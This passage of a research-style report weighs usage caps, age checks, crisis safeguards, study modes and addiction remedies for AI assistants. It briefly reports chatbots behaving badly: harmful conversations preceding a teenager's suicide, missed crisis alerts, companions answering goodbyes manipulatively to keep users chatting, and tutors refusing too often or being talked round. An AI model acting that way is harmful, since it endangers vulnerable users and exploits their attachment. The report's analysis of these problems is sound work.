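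Korean teenagers had easy ways around the law too. They could register with a parent's identity number, and the law didn't cover most phone games, which became far more popular during those years. A teenager who had to quit a computer game at midnight could switch to a phone game.

### How far AI differs from games

Switching is even easier with AI. A Korean teenager who moved from a computer game to a phone game had to start over in a different game, but a programmer who reaches a cap on Claude can paste the same problem into ChatGPT. Break reminders have the same weakness, because Claude's reminders count only time spent with Claude. Someone could use three assistants for 50 minutes each without seeing a reminder set for one hour.

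A limit on the phone or computer itself would be harder to evade if it covered AI assistants as a group. But researchers in the deactivation experiment couldn't detect every assistant on participants' phones.

Caps may work better on companion apps, because people are often attached to a particular character. A user who reaches the cap could open another app, but a new companion would have no record of their past conversations. The same attachment makes losing access more painful, so the people for whom a cap works best might also be the ones it upsets most.

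Age limits depend on knowing who is a minor. California requires its notice only for users the operator *knows* are minors, so a 15-year-old who claims to be 19 may never see it. *ChatGPT will now remind teens to take breaks* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reports that OpenAI now estimates users' ages. This should catch some of these teenagers, but it will miss others and mistake some adults for teenagers, and those adults could lose access partway through a task.

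People also need AI assistants for work and study, which is rarely true of games. A two-hour daily cap would hardly affect an accountant in a quiet week but could make them miss the deadline for annual accounts. A cap high enough for busy weeks would be far too high for someone who loses sleep because of two hours of chat. Limiting late-night use would separate these cases better than a daily cap, though it would still block people who work night shifts. Letting users choose the restricted hours would mostly solve that problem.

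It isn't clear what counts as a session with a coding agent. Suppose a programmer sends a prompt at midnight, sleeps while the agent works, then gets up at 1 a.m. to check the result and send another. This takes perhaps five minutes of active use per hour, so a cap on active use would allow it all night. A cap on the agent's working time would end the temptation to check, but it would also stop agents whose users sleep through the night.

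### When a cap interrupts a crisis

The most serious objection to hard caps is that they might cut off someone in distress. Unlike a game, a chatbot that closes at midnight might do so just after a teenager has mentioned wanting to die.

A simple timer cuts off helpful conversations as well as harmful ones. OpenAI argues in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* that ChatGPT can offer people a supportive space and guide them towards friends, family or professionals. It sometimes does, but long conversations can also contribute to harm. California's 2026 law is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after harmful conversations with ChatGPT.

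A sensible cap would therefore make an exception when someone shows signs of crisis and connect them with human help before the chat closes. California's 2025 law already requires companion chatbots to refer people who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. The Chinese rules require providers to step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact when someone's life is at risk.

These safeguards may not work reliably. In tests by the non-profit Common Sense Media, reported by Geo News, ChatGPT for Teens often alerted parents late or not at all when test accounts discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. It also didn't reliably suggest a crisis hotline or professional help. OpenAI replied that parental controls may not have been fully active during much of the testing, since linking accounts can take hours. Common Sense Media said some accounts had been linked for long enough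 and still produced no timely alerts. If detection of these conversations fails this often, a hard cap can't safely depend on it.

A cap could instead leave a limited service open after hours that would help someone reach a person but not continue a romance or a story. Warning people well before a cap takes effect would also help, since losing an AI companion overnight can cause grief. Character.AI at least gave its teenage users almost four weeks' notice. A reminder that users can dismiss carries much less of this risk, which is one good argument for it even though its effects are weak.

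### Whose choice should count?

Some people object that caps are paternalistic, since an adult who talks to a chatbot until 3 a.m. is mostly harming their own sleep, and companies don't usually limit how long people can read novels. Ambrose (2026), of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, warns against moral panic and blanket bans even for children. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose says many chatbot bills copy ineffective approaches from social media and could cut children off from useful tools. Ambrose prefers parental controls and safeguards against documented harms.

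The phone experiment weakens this objection but doesn't refute it. Most participants who could set limits did so, and on average people were willing to give up a few dollars for a few weeks' access to the feature. They evidently didn't see every limit as an attack on their freedom. If the programmer decides at 6 p.m. to stop at 11, a lock enforces the programmer's own decision, while a "Continue" button makes it easy to go back on it at 11. But the participants chose their own limits, so the experiment supports offering strict limits, not imposing them.

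Offering optional session caps would hardly affect other users, since anyone who never wants to be locked out could leave the feature off. People who keep failing to stop could make their cap binding. It is hard to see a good objection to this on grounds of free choice.

Self-set limits miss people who don't realise they have a problem. Allcott and colleagues found that participants were only partly aware of their lack of self-control, and someone deeply attached to an AI companion may be even less aware. Default settings that users can change are a reasonable compromise. Google's *Take a break reminder* explains that YouTube can pause a video until the viewer dismisses a reminder. The feature is on by default for users aged 13 to 17 and off for adults, and both groups can change it. An AI company could do the same with a closing time and let parents decide whether their child may change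 it.

South Korea took a similar approach to games when it abolished the shutdown law at the start of 2022. It kept a system that lets parents and children ask games companies to block play at hours they choose.

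## Does it help more to change how people use AI than how much?

For learning, changing how people use AI probably helps more than changing how much they use it. Students usually learn more from an AI assistant that makes them do some of the work, and a cap on hours can't make an assistant do that. But people who have lost control of their use may need a limit before they can keep to a better way of using AI.

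Suppose two students each spend an hour a night on algebra with a chatbot. One pastes in every problem and copies the solution, while the other tries each problem and asks for a hint when stuck. Cutting both to half an hour would take useful help from the second student and still leave the first enough time to copy ten answers. Measuring hours also misses why people use a chatbot. Emotional use is more closely linked to problematic use than frequency is, so someone who opens a chatbot at 11 p.m. to escape dread about work is in more danger than someone who opens it for a recipe.

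Contractor and Reyes cite a study of Chinese secondary students in which AI use lowered exam scores mainly among those who finished their homework fastest. AI users who spent as long on homework as students without AI scored just as well as them. The fast finishers may already have cared less about the subject, but a time limit could easily restrict the slower, more careful students most.

How people use AI may also affect how similar their work becomes. In Contractor and Reyes's own trial, students with access to AI wrote essays that were no more alike than those of students without it. This may be because more of the students with access asked the AI to explain concepts (56%) than to draft text (29%). Contractor and Reyes suggest instead that open-ended questions leave room for many answers, but this seems less likely, because the short stories that became more alike in other experiments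 were open-ended too. All the essays on a topic also drew on the same introductory reading, so they may have been similar even without AI.

### Why better habits may need a limit

Using AI well takes self-control, which some people have lost. The student with the companion app might resolve to use it only for practising Spanish, but would then have to decide with every message whether to keep to that, often after midnight when tired and upset. The student could instead decide once, in advance, to lock the app at midnight.

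Something similar happens to students who aren't addicted. *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations using AI TAs with Optional Guardrails* (2025) describes a programming assistant that gave guidance instead of solutions unless students switched this restriction off. Their main reasons were wanting help with a problem, time pressure, poor self-regulation and curiosity. Some of the people who most need an optional safeguard are therefore likely to turn it off.

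### Making people think first

*To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, tested three "cognitive forcing" designs, which are meant to make people think before they accept an AI's suggestion. People had to make their own decision before seeing the suggestion, wait for it, or click to ask for it. In an experiment with 199 people, these designs reduced overreliance more than showing the AI's explanations did. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most.

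Newer tutoring systems apply the same idea to learning. The assistant in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) ignores requests for the final answer, and users can unlock a hint or the solution only after attempting the current step.

*Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (Pisan, 2026) describes a programming tutor with eight levels of help, from encouragement to the full solution. The levels in between include a question about the next step, a worked example of a different problem and an outline with blanks. Ordinary software, not the language model, sets the maximum level from the student's record, so a student can't argue the tutor into giving more. Students with weaker records get more help. The tutor met all four of Pisan's targets for withholding answers without refusing honest requests, but only in automated tests, many of them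 with scripted students. Nobody has yet measured whether real students learn more from it.

Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that steered some learners, chosen at random, towards a particular way of using the same AI tool as the rest. The table shows how the steering affected their later test scores.

| How researchers steered learners | Effect on scores, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
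| A tutor that withheld answers | +0.18 |
| A set sequence of prompts | +0.78 |
| Written guidance (one trial) | +0.22 |
| Written guidance (another trial) | No improvement |
| A requirement to take notes | +0.13 to +0.14 |
| A tutor that led students through the steps | No clear difference from ChatGPT |

The first row is the Turkish trial in which hints removed the harm that unrestricted GPT-4 did to exam scores. An effect of about 0.2 is more typical of these experiments than 0.78. Advice alone looks unreliable, since students in the second guidance trial pasted in fewer questions but did no better on the exam. *Structured Prompts, Better Outcomes?* (2025) also found that a structured ChatGPT interface had no direct effect on learning or performance in a graduate robotics course.

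There is less evidence for the rule that people should try before they get help. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial in British classrooms in which AI tutoring began only after a student got a question wrong. But the comparison group also had to answer first and then got pre-written hints, so the trial compared kinds of help and did not test the value of a first attempt.

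Trying a task before seeing an AI's answer also takes more time. In *Hint-Writing with Deferred AI Assistance* (2026), some data science students wrote a hint for a faulty program, saw an AI's version and then wrote another. They spent longer on the activity than students in the other groups. Any gain from trying first could come from the extra practice, so a fair test would give everyone the same amount of time.

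### Do study modes work?

The big AI companies now offer think-first designs as optional settings, including ChatGPT's Study Mode, Gemini's Guided Learning and Claude's Learning Mode. According to *Towards AI Agents for Course Instruction in Higher Education* (2025), Study Mode asks questions and gives hints instead of showing the full answer straight away, and Guided Learning explains ideas gradually and checks understanding.

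The best evidence for one of these modes, Guided Learning, comes from a trial in Sierra Leone. Contractor and Reyes describe the trial, which the LearnLM Team ran in 48 mathematics classrooms with 1,763 students. For eight weeks, randomly chosen classrooms used Guided Learning in half of their weekly lessons, while the others had ordinary teaching. The Guided Learning classes then scored 0.26 standard deviations higher on a test taken without AI. If scores followed a bell curve, their average student would score higher than about 60% of students in the other classes.

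This is a good result, but it doesn't show that withholding answers caused it. The trial compared Guided Learning with ordinary lessons, not with an unrestricted chatbot, which might also have helped. Students also used Guided Learning in class, where a teacher could notice if they switched to something else.

These modes don't always withhold answers either. *TeachLM* (2025) tested all three by hand and found that ChatGPT still gave answers away with little prompting. None of the three spent much time finding out what the student already knew. The models have changed a lot since then, so this may no longer be true.

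### How students get around the hints

Students learn nothing from a good hint if they ignore it. In *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did*, Kobler, Clemson and colleagues (2026) analysed 500 conversations between university students and AI assistants. Even with assistants designed to guide them, students mainly wanted answers in 66.5% of conversations, compared with 92% with an unrestricted assistant. The assistants served different courses, so their design may not explain the whole gap.

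Kobler and colleagues also report that students ignored guidance in 49% of their responses to it, rephrased the question to avoid it in 21% and demanded the answer in 18%. If these percentages covered all the guidance, the study's resistance score, which counts an ignored hint as a half and a demand for the answer as one, would be at least 0.43, but it averaged about 0.23. The percentages may describe only the exchanges in which students resisted, so they don't establish that students reject nearly nine hints in ten.

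Students may resist stricter AI tutors more. In a biochemistry course that used a flexible tutor first and a stricter one later, the resistance score rose from 0.16 to 0.33. But the course introduced the stricter tutor closer to the final exams, and nearly 60% of that tutor's use came in a single exam week, so the rise may partly reflect students wanting quick answers before an exam.

*Guardrails or Roadblocks?* (Eastwood, Denny and Narne, 2026) compared four AI teaching assistants in a randomized trial with 132 programming students. Students gave the lowest ratings to one that taught through questions and could see both the problem and their solution. Low ratings don't mean that students learned less, as the cognitive forcing experiment showed, but they matter if students can stop using the assistant. Pisan warns that students will go back to unrestricted chatbots if a tutor refuses too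 often.

If a study mode raised scores by 0.2 standard deviations among students who kept it on, but 70% switched it off and gained nothing, the class average would rise by only 0.06. Building the mode into lessons, as in Sierra Leone, may help more than slightly improving its hints.

### What people try when they can't stop

The evidence is much weaker for compulsive use. Shen and colleagues found 79 Reddit entries in which people rated their attempts to recover from chatbot addiction. The most common approach was to break the habit, often by deleting the app or account. Thirteen people found this helpful and 15 did not. One person had repeatedly deleted their ChatGPT account and chats and still couldn't stop.

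Replacing the chatbot with something similar got better reviews. People with a roleplay habit described hobbies or other outlets as helpful in 18 of the 19 entries about them. They wrote stories, drew, played games or joined roleplay groups without AI. One suggested choosing hobbies that match the characters, so that someone who roleplays with chefs might try new recipes.

Making real connections seemed to work for a different group. All four people with a companion habit who tried it found it helpful, while none of the three with a roleplay habit did. This would make sense if people with a companion habit miss company and those with a roleplay habit miss stories. But four posts are weak evidence for UBC's summary that relationships "helped reduce dependence the most" for emotionally attached users. Even if success had nothing to do with the type of addiction, a split this perfect would occur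 by chance about one time in 35, and looking at several strategies, as the researchers did, makes finding one more likely.

Perceived success in forum posts is weak evidence. People who took up cooking and relapsed may never mention the cooking, and people who feel cured may reinstall the app within days. The comparison between strategies is also unfair, because "breaking the habit" is almost the same as recovering, so anyone who doesn't quit has failed at it, but someone can find a new hobby helpful while still using the chatbot every night.

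### Peer groups and treatment

Some people seek help in groups modelled on Alcoholics Anonymous. One of them, Internet and Technology Addicts Anonymous, has seen an influx of chatbot users, according to a WIRED report relayed by K-News in *Некоторые пользователи чат-ботов начали обращаться к программе «12 шагов»* (2026), though WIRED gave no count. The fellowship holds about 100 online and 30 in-person meetings a week, but these also serve people with gaming, pornography and social media problems. Golberg (2026) writes in *Accros à ChatGPT ou Claude, ils rejoignent des groupes de parole* that members are looking for a digital sobriety that no health system really offers them.

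The fellowship recommends daily meetings, phone calls to other members and a sponsor, an experienced member who acts as a mentor. Some members give up AI completely, while others use it only when their work requires it. The second approach combines a change in how people use AI with a strict limit, and it would suit a programmer who needs a coding agent during the day but can't stop using it at night. Other members can also notice when someone who uses AI only for work starts using it late at night.

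Internet and Technology Addicts Anonymous' *Recovering from AI Addiction* calls the Alcoholics Anonymous model "proven", but the review it cites is about alcohol. One of the group's recommendations mentions "our impulsive buying dependence", apparently left over from a page about shopping. The group's meetings are free and may relieve loneliness, so they seem worth trying, but their effect on AI use is unknown.

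Professional treatment has better evidence, though that evidence is for gaming and internet addiction. In *Efficacy of Short-term Treatment of Internet and Computer Game Addiction* (2019), Klaus Wölfling and colleagues randomly assigned 143 men to a waiting list or to cognitive behavioral therapy, which teaches people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits. After treatment, 69% of the therapy group were in remission, compared with 24% of those waiting. The gap is large enough to be encouraging, even though the study judged remission by the men's own answers and people on a waiting list may put off changing until their turn comes. The therapy aimed to restore normal internet use rather than end it, so it may suit people who need AI for work.

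The case of the man with five virtual lovers suggests that changing how people use AI may help, because his treatment changed what he used ChatGPT for instead of banning it. But he was only one patient, and he had depression, so he might have improved without the treatment.

### Designing an easier way out

Namvarpour's team at Drexel University wants companies to build some of this help into companion apps, with features that address both how people use them and how much. According to the university, the team proposes several easy ways to leave a chat without a sense of "abruptness or finality", along with usage tracking, emotional check-ins and personalized limits. The team also wants chatbots to avoid posing as human and to build users' confidence in making friends offline.

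The case is strongest for making chats easy to leave, since manipulative replies to a user's goodbye demonstrably keep people chatting. Emotional check-ins could backfire. If a companion asks a lonely student at midnight how they are feeling, the student may well stay another hour to answer. Companies should test check-ins on a random group of users before giving them to everyone.

The table gives the remedy with the best support for each problem. None of the support is strong.

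| Problem | Remedy | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Lost sleep | A closing time that users choose in advance and can't change that night | Weak: self-set limits reduced phone use by 16% in a randomized trial, but nobody seems to have tested them on AI |
| Lost control | Cognitive behavioral therapy, with a binding limit if needed | Weak for AI: one good trial on gaming and internet addiction |
| Unlearned skill | Hints and other designs that leave the work to the learner | Moderate: benefits in four of six randomized experiments, but many students avoid the guidance |
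| Uncritical acceptance | Quick feedback on whether the AI was right | Moderate: it helped in experiments by two teams, but people in one still followed over half of the wrong answers |
| Uniform work | People plan or write the work themselves, or use assistants with different personas | Weak to moderate: a few short experiments, mostly with stories |
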